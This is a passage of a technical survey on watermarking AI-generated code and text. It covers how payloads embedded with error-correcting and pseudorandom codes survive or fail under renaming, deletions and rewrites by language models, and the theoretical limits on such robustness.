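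The marker 101 is also easy to confuse with payload bits. Half of all three-bit strings match it in at least two places, and the codeword in Li and colleagues' example, 10100101, contains it twice. Since the codeword repeats, these false markers also recur at the same spacing as the real ones. Li and colleagues plan to make the markers more distinct from the payload, and they accept that an adversary can manipulate the current ones. Markers would also take up carriers, and most programs have none to spare. A code watermark could instead use the start of each function as a marker, which would take up no carriers, but this would not help if the functions changed order.

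### Searching for pieces that survived

*RMCW* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does not try to read a payload, which removes the need to know positions. Its generation-time watermark uses a secret key to assign each token in the model's vocabulary a number from 0 to 16. It fills a 17-by-17 grid with the values, modulo 17, of a polynomial in two variables of degree at most three. During generation, it makes tokens more likely if their numbers follow the grid row by row. The grid is a codeword of a Reed–Muller code, and the numbers along any straight line follow a polynomial in one variable, also of degree at most three.

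The detector takes 12 evenly spaced tokens and tests whether at least ten of their numbers fit such a polynomial. The 12 tokens can start anywhere in the line, because replacing z with z + 1 in a polynomial gives another of the same degree. Random numbers pass the test about once in 400,000 tries, so a few successes among many samples are strong evidence of a watermark.

Wang and colleagues detected 99.8% of unedited watermarked texts in news-style prose of up to 500 tokens, with a false-positive rate of 1%. After deleting half of the paragraphs or sentences, they still detected 98.1%, while detection of PRC, an earlier watermark based on an error-correcting code, fell to 45.9%. Deleting random words reduced detection more, to 90.0% when they deleted 20% of the words and 39.1% when they deleted 50%. This is probably because the test requires stretches of text with few gaps. If each word is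 one token, the chance that 12 tokens in a row have no gap between them is about 9% with 20% of words deleted and 0.05% with 50% deleted.

With 20% of the words missing, KGW, a simpler watermark that only counts favoured tokens, scored 98.2%, higher than RMCW. KGW does not depend on token positions, but it also carries no payload. RMCW's detector has the same limitation because it accepts any suitable polynomial, so it cannot distinguish one user's text from another's.

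The only test on code included no edits. At the same false-positive rate, Wang and colleagues detected 37.2% of watermarked Python programs, and the watermark reduced the share of working programs from 46.7% to 34.5%. Short programs give the detector few samples. Even in prose, it detected only 55.5% of watermarked texts of 100 tokens.

### Positions that depend on meaning

A decoder can also recognise each carrier by something that edits are unlikely to change. PlaceMark uses the names of files and their top-level definitions, which works well unless someone changes them. In four projects, renaming a tenth of the carrier files corrupted 36% to 49% of the payload bits. Most of the projects also stopped working, but Mohamed and colleagues had not updated references to the renamed files, which a programmer would do.

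*CLASP* (2025) describes another way to locate the bits. Its decoder compares the marked program with the most likely original version and reads the payload from the differences. If the decoder guesses the original well, this could line up the surviving statements even after an edit removes others. Mohamed and colleagues cite a bit accuracy of 76.93% for *CLASP* after full renaming.

SynMark, the generation-time code watermark by Xu and colleagues, splits an 8-bit payload into four blocks of two bits. A neural network assigns each token to one of four states based on all the code before it, and a secret key links each state to a block. Inserted code adds votes, but later tokens keep their blocks as long as the network still gives them the same states.

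Inserting unused code did little damage in tests of SynMark and the older scheme MPAC. On programs by the model OpenCoder, SynMark's bit accuracy fell only from 80.26% to 79.71%. MPAC also lost less than one percentage point, probably because an insertion can change the block only for the few tokens that follow it. Neither scheme counts from the start of the file. Insertions can still weaken a watermark by diluting it. Suresh and colleagues list unused code, along with renaming, among the simple edits that can erase a code watermark.

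SynMark also held up well against renaming. Its bit accuracy on unedited code was between 80% and 89%, depending on the model that wrote the code. After Xu and colleagues renamed every identifier, accuracy was 82% for CodeLlama and 84% for DeepSeek-Coder. Structural changes lowered accuracy far more, to 64% for OpenCoder.

That leaves about 36% of the bits wrong. Any binary code with many payloads loses its guarantee when a quarter of the bits are wrong. The (127,8) BCH code, which has as many payloads as SynMark, corrects up to 31 flips in 127 bits, but this error rate would produce about 45.

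### Bit accuracy is not the share of payloads recovered

The 64% accuracy is the share of bits decoded correctly. One wrong bit is enough to give the wrong identifier, so the decoder can identify the right user far less often than 64% of the time. If each of SynMark's eight bits were right 64% of the time, independently of the others, the decoder would recover the whole payload from only about 3% of programs. At 88.52%, the best result on unedited code, it would recover the whole payload from about 38%.

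The true figures could be higher, because errors may be concentrated in certain programs. If the decoder read 28% of the payloads perfectly and guessed every bit of the rest, the average bit accuracy would also be 64%. Xu and colleagues report only the average, so we cannot tell how often SynMark recovered a whole payload. Li and colleagues report both figures for ARGH-Mark. With 32-bit payloads in unedited news summaries, it read 99.5% of the bits correctly but recovered only 90% of the payloads whole.

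## Can the payload survive when a language model rewrites the program?

A 24-bit payload almost never survives when a capable language model rewrites the whole program. The rewrite can change names, code forms, and the number and order of carriers together. Parts of shorter payloads survive because real models reuse some of the old text. In the best tests so far, decoders read roughly three-quarters to five-sixths of the bits correctly. A BCH code that fits in a typical program cannot reliably correct the rest.

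### Why a rewrite can erase every trace

Choi and colleagues prove that a payload cannot survive one idealised kind of rewriting, in which the rewriter works out what a function does and writes a new one from that description alone. For example, the function `count_passes`, which counts the scores that reach the pass mark, could be marked once with the payload 110 and once with 001. Both versions have the same description, so nothing in the new function can depend on the payload.

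The general proof has four steps:

1. Marking changes only a program's form, so all its marked versions behave in the same way.
2. The rewriter's output depends only on behaviour. Each possible output is therefore equally likely whichever payload the old program carried.
3. The decoder works from that output, so its chance of returning any particular payload is also the same whichever payload was there before.
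4. These chances add up to at most 1. If there are M equally likely payloads, the decoder is right at most one time in M on average.

For a 24-bit payload, that is one time in 17 million. Choi and colleagues state the limit for each payload, but it holds only on average across payloads. For example, a decoder that always returns 110 is right whenever the payload is 110.

Error correction does not change this result, because the check bits are also part of the program's form. Giving the decoder the secret key or a copy of the original program does not help either.

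Choi and colleagues suggest adding a generation-time watermark, since a model that applies one marks everything it writes. But the model that rewrites the program may not apply one. If it does, the new watermark will identify whoever requested the rewrite. The rewrite removes a generation-time payload in the old text as it would any other payload, unless that payload also affected what the program does.

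### Real models do read the old text

The theorem assumes that the rewriter ignores the old names and code forms, but a language model receives them as input and may keep some. Choi and colleagues had five models each refactor 250 files marked with their scheme, using 32 check bits.

| Rewriting model | Payloads recovered |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.4% |
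| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 32.8% |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the five models, often left several variables untouched, or changed the control flow but kept the names. The other four also kept something in a few files. Choi and colleagues recovered six payloads from those four models' 1,000 files. If those models had rewritten the programs from their behaviour alone, the chance of recovering even one would have been about one in 17,000.

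The paper describes the mark as "entirely destroyed" by the stronger models, but the low recovery rates do not prove this, because the decoder can fail when most of the carriers are still intact. With eight check bits, for example, randomly flipping 30% of the carriers prevented any recovery in mid-sized files. A rewrite that added one variable could also have misaligned the votes. The paper does not report how many individual bits survived or whether the rewritten programs still worked.

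### Small changes that add up

A more general argument covers rewriters that keep some of the old text. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without seriously damaging the quality of the output. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions, which appear in a summary from IACR (2023), the cryptographers' association:

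- The attacker can tell whether a changed output is still good.
- The attacker can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. After enough of them, the result no longer depends noticeably on the starting point.

The argument relies mostly on the second assumption. If the attacker keeps making changes and discards any that lower the quality, the output eventually becomes close to a random choice from all the good outputs, even though each step may preserve most of the text. A detector that still flagged it would also have to flag many good outputs that never carried a mark. *Watermarks in the Sand* notes that this is true even if the embedder and detector share a secret key.

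Both assumptions are plausible for code. A test suite can check whether a program still works on the inputs it covers, and a language model can propose the changes. These changes only have to scramble the names and code forms that hold the payload. They do not have to be able to produce every program with the same behaviour, such as those that use a different algorithm.

Slides by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2025) contrast strong watermarks with weak ones, which have to survive only certain permitted changes. A BCH code gives the weak kind of protection, since its guarantee applies only up to t flips. Unigram, the text watermark with a proven limit on the damage per edited token, is similar. The attack in *Watermarks in the Sand* removed Unigram and two other text watermarks with little loss of quality. This does not contradict Unigram's theorem, because the attack can make as many edits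 as it needs.

The impossibility result concerns an attacker who keeps going until the mark is gone, so a payload may still survive a single casual rewrite. *Watermarking in the Sand* (Edelman, Zhang and Barak, 2023) predicts that the result's assumptions will become more realistic as models improve. The gap between GPT-3.5-turbo and the four stronger models fits that prediction.

### How many of MATRIX's detections were luck?

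MATRIX seems to do much better than the scheme Choi and colleagues tested. After GPT-4o rewrote programs marked in both channels, Nie and colleagues still detected a mark in 53.85% of the HumanEval programs and 51.05% of the MBPP programs. As in their other editing tests, they counted detections, not correct payloads.

A program can pass MATRIX's short parity check by luck. If rewriting leaves the carriers random, a channel with four parity equations passes about one time in 16. MATRIX accepts a program if either channel passes, and the chance of that is

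1 − (15/16)² = 12%

In shorter programs, each channel may hold a bare two-bit payload with two equations. The chance then rises to 1 − (3/4)² = 44%, or about 41% after MATRIX rejects all-zero readings.

Ordinary unmarked code passes less often, at most 3.05% of the time in Nie and colleagues' tests. Programmers and models seldom add the underscores and suffixes that MATRIX uses, so most carriers in the name channel read 0. A half-erased mark is more likely to look random because it contains a mix of 0s and 1s.

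Suppose a share s of the programs really kept their marks and the others passed by luck with probability c. The detection rate would then be s + (1 − s) × c. Solving for s gives very different answers for different values of c:

| Chance of passing by luck | Marks that really survived, HumanEval | Marks that really survived, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 52% | 50% |
| 12% | 47% | 44% |
| 44% | 18% | 13% |

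Nie and colleagues do not report running the detector on unmarked programs rewritten by GPT-4o, which would show how often GPT-4o's own style triggers a false detection. Testing rewritten programs that carry another organisation's mark would be even more useful, because those programs would also contain half-erased marks.

The results for ACW, an earlier watermark, are another reason for these tests. Its detection rate after rewriting was only about five to ten percentage points below MATRIX's, even though undoing a single transformation can defeat its detector. GPT-4o may naturally write code that satisfies many of ACW's rules, which would make some of those detections false.

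Programs that pass by chance are also a problem for identification. MATRIX's main code has only four payloads, so such a program will decode to the wrong one about three times in four.

### Comparing the rewrite with the original

*CLASP* instead has the decoder look up the unmarked program in a collection that the code's owner keeps. The search compares function names, variable names, structure and text. A language model then compares the unmarked program with the one being decoded and decides which changes came from the watermark.

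Each of the four payload bits has a class of transformations, which cover names, loops, arithmetic and the organisation of the code. To embed a 1, a language model applies a suitable transformation from the class, and to embed a 0 it leaves the code alone. *CLASP* gives these bit accuracies after GPT-4o rewrote the marked programs:

| Language | SrcMarker | CodeMark | CLASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 50.12% | 48.75% | 76.93% |
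| JavaScript | 50.72% | 49.94% | 79.02% |
| C++ | 49.18% | 49.15% | 83.48% |
| Python | not tested | 50.18% | 79.72% |

Over 99% of the rewritten CLASP programs passed their tests. CLASP's accuracy for Java was 76.93% after GPT-4o rewriting. Mohamed and colleagues cite this figure as its accuracy after full renaming, but full renaming left 82.29% of the bits correct.

Choi and colleagues' theorem implies that having the original cannot help if the rewriter keeps none of the mark's effects. *CLASP*'s results therefore suggest, though not conclusively, that GPT-4o keeps some of them. GPT-4o's own changes can look like watermark transformations, which would make the decoder read extra 1s. If the payloads contained more 1s than 0s, these errors would raise accuracy, and *CLASP* does not report accuracy separately for 0s and 1s. In another test, without the fixed list of transformations, accuracy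 fell to 31.33%. Guessing should give about 50%, so either the payloads or the decoder's answers may have been unbalanced.

CLASP is also harder for an AI provider to use than for the owner of a codebase. The provider would have to keep everything its models wrote and find the right original among many similar functions. The search found the right original every time in a test on Java programs, but *CLASP* reports no separate figure for rewritten code. If the provider's records show who requested each program, finding the original identifies the account without the payload, which adds information only when several people received copies of the same original.

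### Training a watermark against rewriting

RoCoMark, published in November 2026, is a post-hoc watermark trained specifically to survive rewriting. Zhang and colleagues, who are not the group behind *Watermarks in the Sand*, use the neural network CodeT5 to turn a Python function into a list of numbers. Other parts of the system use that list and the payload to choose variable names and a code form. The decoder reads all four payload bits from the numbers for the whole function. Because no bit has its own carrier, adding a variable does not shift the bits after it.

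The training has three stages:

1. In the warm-up, the system learns to embed and read payloads using ordinary renamings and changes of code form.
2. A language model rewrites marked functions, and CodeT5 learns to give each rewritten function nearly the same numbers as the marked one.
3. The embedder and decoder train together on rewritten code, while a second process makes the rewriting requests more damaging. This stage repeats over several rounds.

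Zhang and colleagues tested RoCoMark on rewrites by five language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-5, GPT-5.5, MiMo-V2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They counted only rewritten programs that kept the same interface and passed their tests. On average, the decoder read 75.3% of the bits correctly. The AUROC, which is the chance that a marked program scores higher than an unmarked one, was 74.2%. Guessing would give 50% on both.

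GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the most damage, and GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the least. Zhang and colleagues give exact figures in their text only for MiMo-V2.5-Pro:

| Scheme | AUROC | Whole payloads recovered |
|---|---|---|
| RoCoMark | 74.1% | 46.4% |
| RoSeMary | 71.8% | 40.6% |
| SrcMarker | 69.5% | 36.2% |

These recovery rates are much stronger evidence than MATRIX's detections. Guessing would match a random four-bit payload 6.25% of the time, so a rate of 46.4% shows that the rewritten programs still contained information about the payload. SrcMarker also did far better here than in CLASP's test, where it scored no better than guessing. The tests used different rewriting models, languages and versions of SrcMarker, so results from different papers cannot be ranked reliably.

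Training RoCoMark against rewriting helped only a little. After the warm-up, its AUROC on MiMo's rewrites was 70.6%. The second and third stages raised it to 73.2%. Two more rounds brought it to 74.1%, and a further round gave no improvement.

The training data also left out some of the most drastic rewrites. Zhang and colleagues discarded the 18% of their 110,000 candidates that shared too little text with the marked code. They had no tests for those functions and worried that many of the rewrites no longer worked. With the discarded examples included, AUROC fell to 70.0%.

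RoCoMark's false-match rate of 4.6% applies only when the investigator is checking for a payload chosen in advance. The decoder always returns four bits and never reports a failure, so if an investigator instead asks whose code a file is, the decoder will match every unmarked file to one of the 16 possible payloads. Zhang and colleagues measured the false-match rate on the original unmarked programs, not on rewritten ones.

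### Could a BCH code correct the remaining errors?

An average bit accuracy of 75.3% means that 24.7% of the bits are wrong. Suppose each bit flips independently with probability p = 0.247. Information theory then gives the channel's *capacity*, the largest amount of information that each embedded bit can reliably carry:

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) = 0.1935

A 24-bit payload therefore needs at least 24/0.1935 ≈ 124 embedded bits. Even the best code of that length would often fail, because the capacity can be approached only with very long codewords. A 99% chance of recovery requires about 230 bits, according to a standard approximation for shorter codes.

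Most programs are too small for this. In Choi and colleagues' scheme, GPT-4.1's files had room for 92 bits on average, and three-quarters of them had room for 114 or fewer. Llama 4's files averaged 52 bits, with a maximum of 144. Those carriers are also much more fragile than RoCoMark's payload. RoCoMark embeds four bits in a function, and an eight-bit version was only 91% accurate before any rewriting.

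BCH codes fall well short of the theoretical limit because the usual decoder stops at t flips. With independent flips at the same rate, the codes discussed earlier would perform as follows:

| Code | Flips corrected | Average flips | Payloads recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| (63,24) | 7 | 15.6 | 0.6% |
| (127,29) | 21 | 31.4 | 2% |
| (127,8) | 31 | 31.4 | about half |

The (127,8) code recovers about half of the payloads, but it can distinguish only 256 of them.

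A guarantee is even harder to achieve. An error rate of 24.7% is just below 25%, the point at which no code can guarantee correction for a large set of payloads. Known codes that guarantee correction at 24.7% need many thousands of embedded bits to carry a 24-bit payload. Because 24.7% is an average, many programs will have higher error rates.

An editor can also have a language model rewrite the program more than once. If a second rewrite flipped each bit independently at the same rate, 37% of the bits would be wrong, and a 24-bit payload would need at least 500 embedded bits. After a third, 44% would be wrong. This is a simple version of the argument in *Watermarks in the Sand*, where repeated changes gradually remove all trace of the starting point.

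### The errors probably come in clusters

The flips are unlikely to be independent, because a model that keeps a function's structure and most of its names may preserve every bit, while one that rewrites the function from scratch may destroy them all. Zhang and colleagues tested the warm-up version of RoCoMark with four rewriting requests, each encouraging broader changes than the one before, and their results fit this pattern. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

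| Rewriting request | Bits right | Whole payloads right | Expected if flips were independent | Wrong bits in each failed payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (narrowest) | 79.4% | 56.7% | 39.6% | 1.9 of 4 |
| 2 | 76.1% | 51.4% | 33.6% | 2.0 of 4 |
| 3 | 73.4% | 44.2% | 29.0% | 1.9 of 4 |
| 4 (broadest) | 63.6% | 30.9% | 16.3% | 2.1 of 4 |

The decoder recovered far more whole payloads than it would have if the bits had flipped independently. When it failed, it got about two of the four bits wrong, close to the 2.1 expected from guessing. Most programs therefore seem to have kept either nearly all of the payload or almost none of it. Part of this pattern may come from the decoder, which reads all four bits from the same set of numbers.

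If bit errors are concentrated in some programs, that limits how many payloads any error-correcting code can recover. If every bit in every program independently had a 24.7% chance of being wrong, a long enough codeword would recover almost every payload. But the average error rate would be the same if about half the programs kept every bit and the bits read from the rest were no better than random guesses. In that case, no error-correcting code could recover much more than half of the payloads.

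Error correction is most useful for programs between these extremes. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote a function that subtracts one list of numbers from another. RoCoMark's decoder returned 1001 instead of 1011, one wrong bit that a short BCH code could have corrected if the check bits had survived. Researchers would need to embed longer codewords and count the wrong bits in each rewritten program to find out how common such cases are, but none of these studies reports that count.

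RoCoMark's average of 75.3% covers both narrow and broad rewriting requests, but someone trying to remove the payload can choose the most damaging one. At the 63.6% accuracy in the last row of the table, the capacity for independent flips falls to about 0.054 bits per embedded bit. A 24-bit payload would need about 450 embedded bits, more than the largest GPT-4.1 file in Choi and colleagues' collection could hold.

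## Would a secret key or a different code give a stronger guarantee?

A secret key can stop an editor from choosing which codeword bits to damage, but it doesn't limit how many the editor damages. It also helps little if the decoder stops at the correction radius. With 127 carriers, a keyed code and a decoder that compares the program with every possible codeword can correct any 29 flips about 99.5% of the time, while the BCH code for the same payload guarantees correction of 21. With 63 carriers, about as many as a typical program holds, the gain is only one flip.

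### Shuffling and masking the codeword

Coding theorists call whatever changes the bits between encoder and decoder a *channel*, which here is the editor. *A new approach to information theory* (Lipton, 1994) showed that a code that handles average errors can also handle deliberately chosen ones, provided the channel has only realistic computing power.

The encoder and decoder share two secrets: a random permutation π, which puts the codeword's positions in a new order, and a random mask R, a string of bits as long as the codeword. Lipton's blog post *Worst Case Complexity* (2009) gives the steps, in which ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ:

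1. The encoder turns the payload into a codeword X.
2. It shuffles X and flips the bits where the mask has a 1, which gives Y = π(X) ⊕ R.
3. The editor flips some bits. If N is a string with 1s in the flipped positions, the decoder receives Y ⊕ N.
4. The decoder removes the mask and reverses the shuffle, which gives π⁻¹(Y ⊕ N ⊕ R) = X ⊕ π⁻¹(N).

The decoder now has the original codeword with the editor's flips in shuffled positions. Those positions are random as long as the editor's choice of which bits to flip does not depend on π.

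Shuffling alone would not be enough. The (15,7) codeword 0000110 10010101 has six 1s before and after shuffling. If an editor changes any four of the 1s to 0, the resulting word has two 1s, which puts it two flips from the all-zero codeword, and the decoder returns the payload 0000000. The editor doesn't need to know where any bit belongs to do this. A team that converts camelCase names to snake_case changes 1s to 0s in this way.

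With the mask, a visible 1 is as likely to stand for a 0 as for a 1. *On Locally Decodable Codes in Resource Bounded Channels* (2019) explains that the mask can turn the codeword into any string, whatever the permutation, so the string in the program reveals nothing about the permutation.

A truly random permutation and mask for 63 positions take about 353 secret bits. A pseudorandom generator can produce both from a shorter key, but the guarantee then holds only if the editor's computing power is limited, because an editor with unlimited power could try every short key.

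### What the key does for a BCH code

With a secret key, the (63,24) BCH decoder still corrects any seven flips and fails on any eight, but an editor without the key can no longer deliberately pick eight that make it return someone else's identifier. Each codeword has 651 neighbours at the minimum distance of 15, and the decoder returns any given one of them for 6,435 of the 3.9 billion possible patterns of eight flips. Eight flips made without the key therefore produce a wrong identifier about once in 900 attempts, and the decoder reports a failure the rest of the time.

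The mask also solves the problem of unmarked programs that read as the all-zero codeword. When the decoder removes the mask, it turns those zeros into a random-looking string. The provider can check in advance that this string does not decode to anyone's identifier.

Much of the damage to code remains even with a secret permutation. Putting every name in a typical file into snake_case flips about 21 bits, and scattering those flips does not reduce their number. A missing carrier still shifts the later bits before the decoder can unshuffle them. Anyone who obtains the key can again target particular bits. An editor who can query the decoder freely also gets answers that depend on the permutation, so later edits may depend on it too.

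Reusing the key causes another problem. *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise* (Micali, Peikert and colleagues) points out that each part of a scrambling key is safe for only one message. If two programs carry different payloads under the same key, comparing them cancels the mask and exposes the difference between their codewords, in shuffled order. A fresh key for each program avoids this, but an investigator who finds a file on the web does not know which key to use. Trying a million keys on an unmarked file with the (63,24) code would produce about 1,100 false matches.

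*Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) solves this for images by embedding a fresh random number, protected by its own error correction, and deriving the payload's mask from it. The random number takes 64 bits before any check bits are added. A typical Python file in Choi and colleagues' collection has room for only 64 bits in total, which would leave no space for the check bits or the payload.

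### Listing the candidates and checking them

Shared secret randomness helps most when many bits are wrong. *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* (Guruswami and Smith, 2010) explains that if between a quarter and a half of the bits can flip, long codes can still carry a useful payload through random errors, but the payload's share of the codeword has to shrink towards zero to survive worst-case errors. If the sender and receiver share a secret permutation and mask, the payload's share can be as large against worst-case errors as against random ones.

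Without a shared secret, the guarantee depends on what the editor can see. Guruswami and Smith construct codes that work as well as they would against random flips, provided the editor picks the flips without looking at the codeword. If the editor can look at each bit before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip more than a quarter of the bits, no code whose payload takes up a fixed share of the codeword can reliably return a single answer. This holds even if the editor never compares one bit with another.

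A *list decoder* avoids this limit by returning several candidate payloads, one of which is correct. For attribution, that would mean a list of suspects. Micali and colleagues add a way to choose among them:

1. The encoder adds a counter to the payload and signs both with a private key.
2. It encodes the payload, counter and signature together as one codeword.
3. The decoder lists all the nearby candidates and discards those without a valid signature.
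4. If several remain, it takes the one with the highest counter.

For long codewords, this works against any editor with limited computing power who flips fewer than half of the bits. It works even if the editor has all the information the decoder uses, so a provider could publish the decoder. But Micali and colleagues also prove that an editor who knows the encoder's secrets can again cause wrong answers by flipping little more than a quarter of the bits.

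Programs are too small for this method, because a signature in the common Ed25519 format takes 512 bits, more than the largest GPT-4.1 file that Choi and colleagues measured could hold. The counter is also less useful for code, because Micali and colleagues assume that messages arrive in order, and an investigator may find a two-year-old file after a new one.

They also describe a version with a shorter authentication tag, in which the encoder and decoder share a secret key. With a 24-bit payload, the provider could do this without a list decoder by computing the tagged codeword for each of the 16.8 million accounts and picking the one closest to the program.

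### Searching every codeword

In *Look It Up*, Janas and colleagues use a similar method for prose, but without a separate tag. They derive a random linear code from a secret key and add a secret offset, which serves the same purpose as Lipton's mask. Each 24-bit payload gets a 127-bit codeword, one bit per token, and the decoder picks the nearest of the 16.8 million codewords. The codeword table takes up 256 MB, and searching it by Hamming distance takes about four milliseconds.

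The measured minimum distance of their code is 35, so it guarantees correction of 17 flips. They also tested a version that replaces the table with a standard BCH code. For 24-bit payloads it uses the (127,29) code, which corrects 21 flips and leaves five payload bits spare. The BCH code has the stronger guarantee, yet it recovered fewer payloads, especially from instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow instructions). These are the shares of whole payloads recovered from unedited text:

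| Model | Tokens | Hamming search | Levenshtein search | BCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 127 | 99.3% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 127 | 90.2% | 61.6% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 200 | 99.6% | 90.6% | 39.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 127 | 96.3% | 76.4% | 64.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 200 | 100% | 96.7% | 43.8% |

The difference in decoders explains the random code's advantage better than the "structured constraints" of BCH, which Janas and colleagues blame. The usual BCH decoder corrects at most 21 flips, whereas the search used for the random code always finds the nearest codeword, however far away it is.

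A guarantee of 17 flips means only that some pattern of 18 causes an error. In this code, 18 flips cause an error when they all fall among the 35 positions where the true codeword differs from a neighbouring one. For one such neighbour, about 4.5 billion of the 3.3 × 10²¹ possible patterns of 18 flips do so. Nearly every other pattern leaves the true codeword nearest.

The number of flips that the search can usually correct follows from a formula used earlier for random strings. To an editor without the key, every other codeword is a random string. If the editor flips s bits, the chance that some wrong codeword is at least as close as the true one is at most

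2ᵏ × V/2ⁿ

where V is now the number of words within s flips of a given word. This holds for every pattern of s flips that the editor chooses without knowing anything about the key. With 24 payload bits and 127 carriers, the chance is about 0.5% for 29 flips, 1.7% for 30 and 48% for 33. In smaller codes the search gains much less:

| Carriers | Payload bits | Flips a BCH code guarantees | Flips a keyed search corrects at least 99% of the time |
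|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 24 | 7 | 8 |
| 63 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 127 | 24 | 21 | 29 |

The instruction-tuned models fall in the range where this matters. Their word choices are so predictable that the embedder often cannot encode the intended bit, and over 14% of the bits are wrong before anyone edits the text. That is about 20 errors in 127 bits, close to the 21 that the BCH code can correct. The BCH version does worse on longer texts because Janas and colleagues have to shorten a 255-bit code to 200 bits. The shortened code corrects 27 flips, but they expect about 29.

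Searching all the codewords of a BCH code would also correct many error patterns beyond the guaranteed radius of 21, while keeping the guarantee within that radius. Janas and colleagues did not test this combination.

The extra correction also produces more false matches. If the search accepts any string within 29 flips of a codeword, it will accept about one random string in 200. A BCH decoder that stops at 21 flips and checks the five spare bits accepts about one in 16 million. A provider that scans a million unmarked files might tolerate the BCH decoder's rate but not the search's.

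### Results after edits

Janas and colleagues changed 10% of the tokens in 200-token texts carrying 20-bit payloads by inserting random words, deleting words, substituting synonyms or having a language model paraphrase one passage. They report that the Hamming and BCH versions are brittle because an insertion or deletion shifts the later bits. They give figures only for the version that searches by Levenshtein distance, which performed best against deletions and light paraphrasing and still recovered nearly 60% of the payloads after insertions.

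Levenshtein distance makes decoding less reliable even without edits, because codewords are closer together under it than under Hamming distance. This probably explains why the Levenshtein search recovered only 61.6% of the payloads from the shorter Llama Instruct texts, compared with 90.2% using Hamming distance.

Synonym substitutions mostly leave the positions intact, but the BCH version would probably have trouble correcting them too. Each token's bit depends on the token before it, so replacing 20 of 200 tokens can randomise up to 40 bits and make about 20 of them wrong. The Llama 2 model gets about 6% of the other bits wrong even without edits, which brings the total to about 30 errors, more than the 27 the BCH code can correct. By the formula above, a Hamming search can usually correct more than 50.

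### Giving each bit many votes

*Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text via Error Correction Code* (Qu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to scatter the damage with a secret key. A keyed hash of the preceding token, rather than a fixed position in the text, determines which codeword bit each new token helps encode. Inserting a token therefore disturbs only the bit assignments next to it.

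In one example, the payload 0111 becomes the codeword 0111010. The first bit gets 10 votes for the correct value and 11 against, and all the other bits have clear majorities. The (7,4) code corrects the one wrong bit.

In their main tests, they encoded 12 payload bits as a 23-bit codeword that can be decoded correctly with up to three wrong bits. They recovered the payload from 98.4% of unedited 200-token texts, and from 90.8% after pasting in 50 other tokens. An earlier voting scheme without error correction recovered it from 85.6% and 58.4%, respectively.

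Qu and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage edits can do. One edit can disturb the votes of both the changed token and the token after it. They assume these votes fall on random codeword bits and calculate the probability that more than three bits lose their majority. For a 200-token text with 20 wrong votes before any edits, 12 edits destroy the payload with a probability of at most 0.078%. Unlike the BCH guarantee, this limit allows a small chance of failure, but it is measured in text edits and covers insertions and deletions.

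The published version, *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), uses a Reed–Solomon code. It divides the payload into segments, assigns each token to a segment and decides each segment's value by voting. The code then corrects wrong segments, however many bits in each are wrong. For 20-bit payloads in 200-token texts, the proof covers an average of 17 edits.

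In a program, two renamings could use up those 17 edits, since each occurrence of a name counts as an edit. Repetition also undermines the assumption that votes are spread at random. When the hash depends on one preceding token, every token that follows the same variable name votes on the same bit. Code often repeats names, brackets and commas, so some bits may get dozens of votes and others none. Renaming one common variable would then move many votes at once.

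### Codes that look random

A *pseudorandom code*, which Christ and Gunn introduced in 2024, is an error-correcting code whose codewords look like random bits to anyone without the key. The encoder makes fresh random choices for each text, so the same payload gives different codewords. This solves the problem of reusing Lipton's permutation and mask.

In *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass describe how to put such a codeword into text without changing the model's usual choices. For each token, the embedder draws two candidates from the model and uses a secret function to turn each into a 0 or a 1. If the two bits differ, it keeps the candidate that matches the next codeword bit; otherwise it keeps either one. When the model is equally likely to produce a 0 or a 1, the chosen token matches the codeword 75% of the time. The match rate falls to 59% when one value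 has a 90% chance, and to 50% when the next token is certain.

*Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) addresses insertions and deletions. Each symbol in its code identifies a position in an underlying codeword and indicates that this position holds a 1, regardless of where the symbol appears in the text. Deleting the symbol loses that 1 but doesn't change the meaning of later symbols. Because each symbol must be able to identify any position, the method needs a large alphabet and very unpredictable text.

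The 2026 results by Mazor and colleagues require much less unpredictability. A constant share of the tokens in a long enough passage must each carry one bit of entropy, which is as much uncertainty as a coin toss. The watermarks compare as follows:

| Watermark | Damage it survives | Who chooses the damage | Entropy needed per token | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and Gunn | Nearly half of the tokens replaced | Chance | Grows with the vocabulary | LPN is hard |
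| Golowich and Moitra | A constant share of insertions, deletions and replacements | The editor | Grows with the security level | Certain simple pseudorandom functions exist |
| Mazor and colleagues | Nearly half of the tokens replaced | Chance | One bit | LPN is hard |
| Mazor and colleagues, second version | A very small constant share of edits | The editor | One bit, throughout the text | "Permuted codes" look random |

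Learning parity with noise (LPN) is the problem of solving equations over bits when some of the given answers are wrong. Cryptographers have studied it for decades, while Mazor and colleagues call the permuted-codes assumption non-standard.

The rows that assume random damage do not cover renaming. Mazor and colleagues let the editor choose each word's replacement in advance, but whether each occurrence is replaced is then random and independent of the others, whereas renaming replaces every occurrence.

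No binary scheme can go much further than the "nearly half" in the table. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) proves that a binary watermark cannot reliably survive changes to more than half of its encoded bits, even if it carries no payload. The constructions by Mazor and colleagues carry no payload, so they can detect a mark but cannot identify an account.

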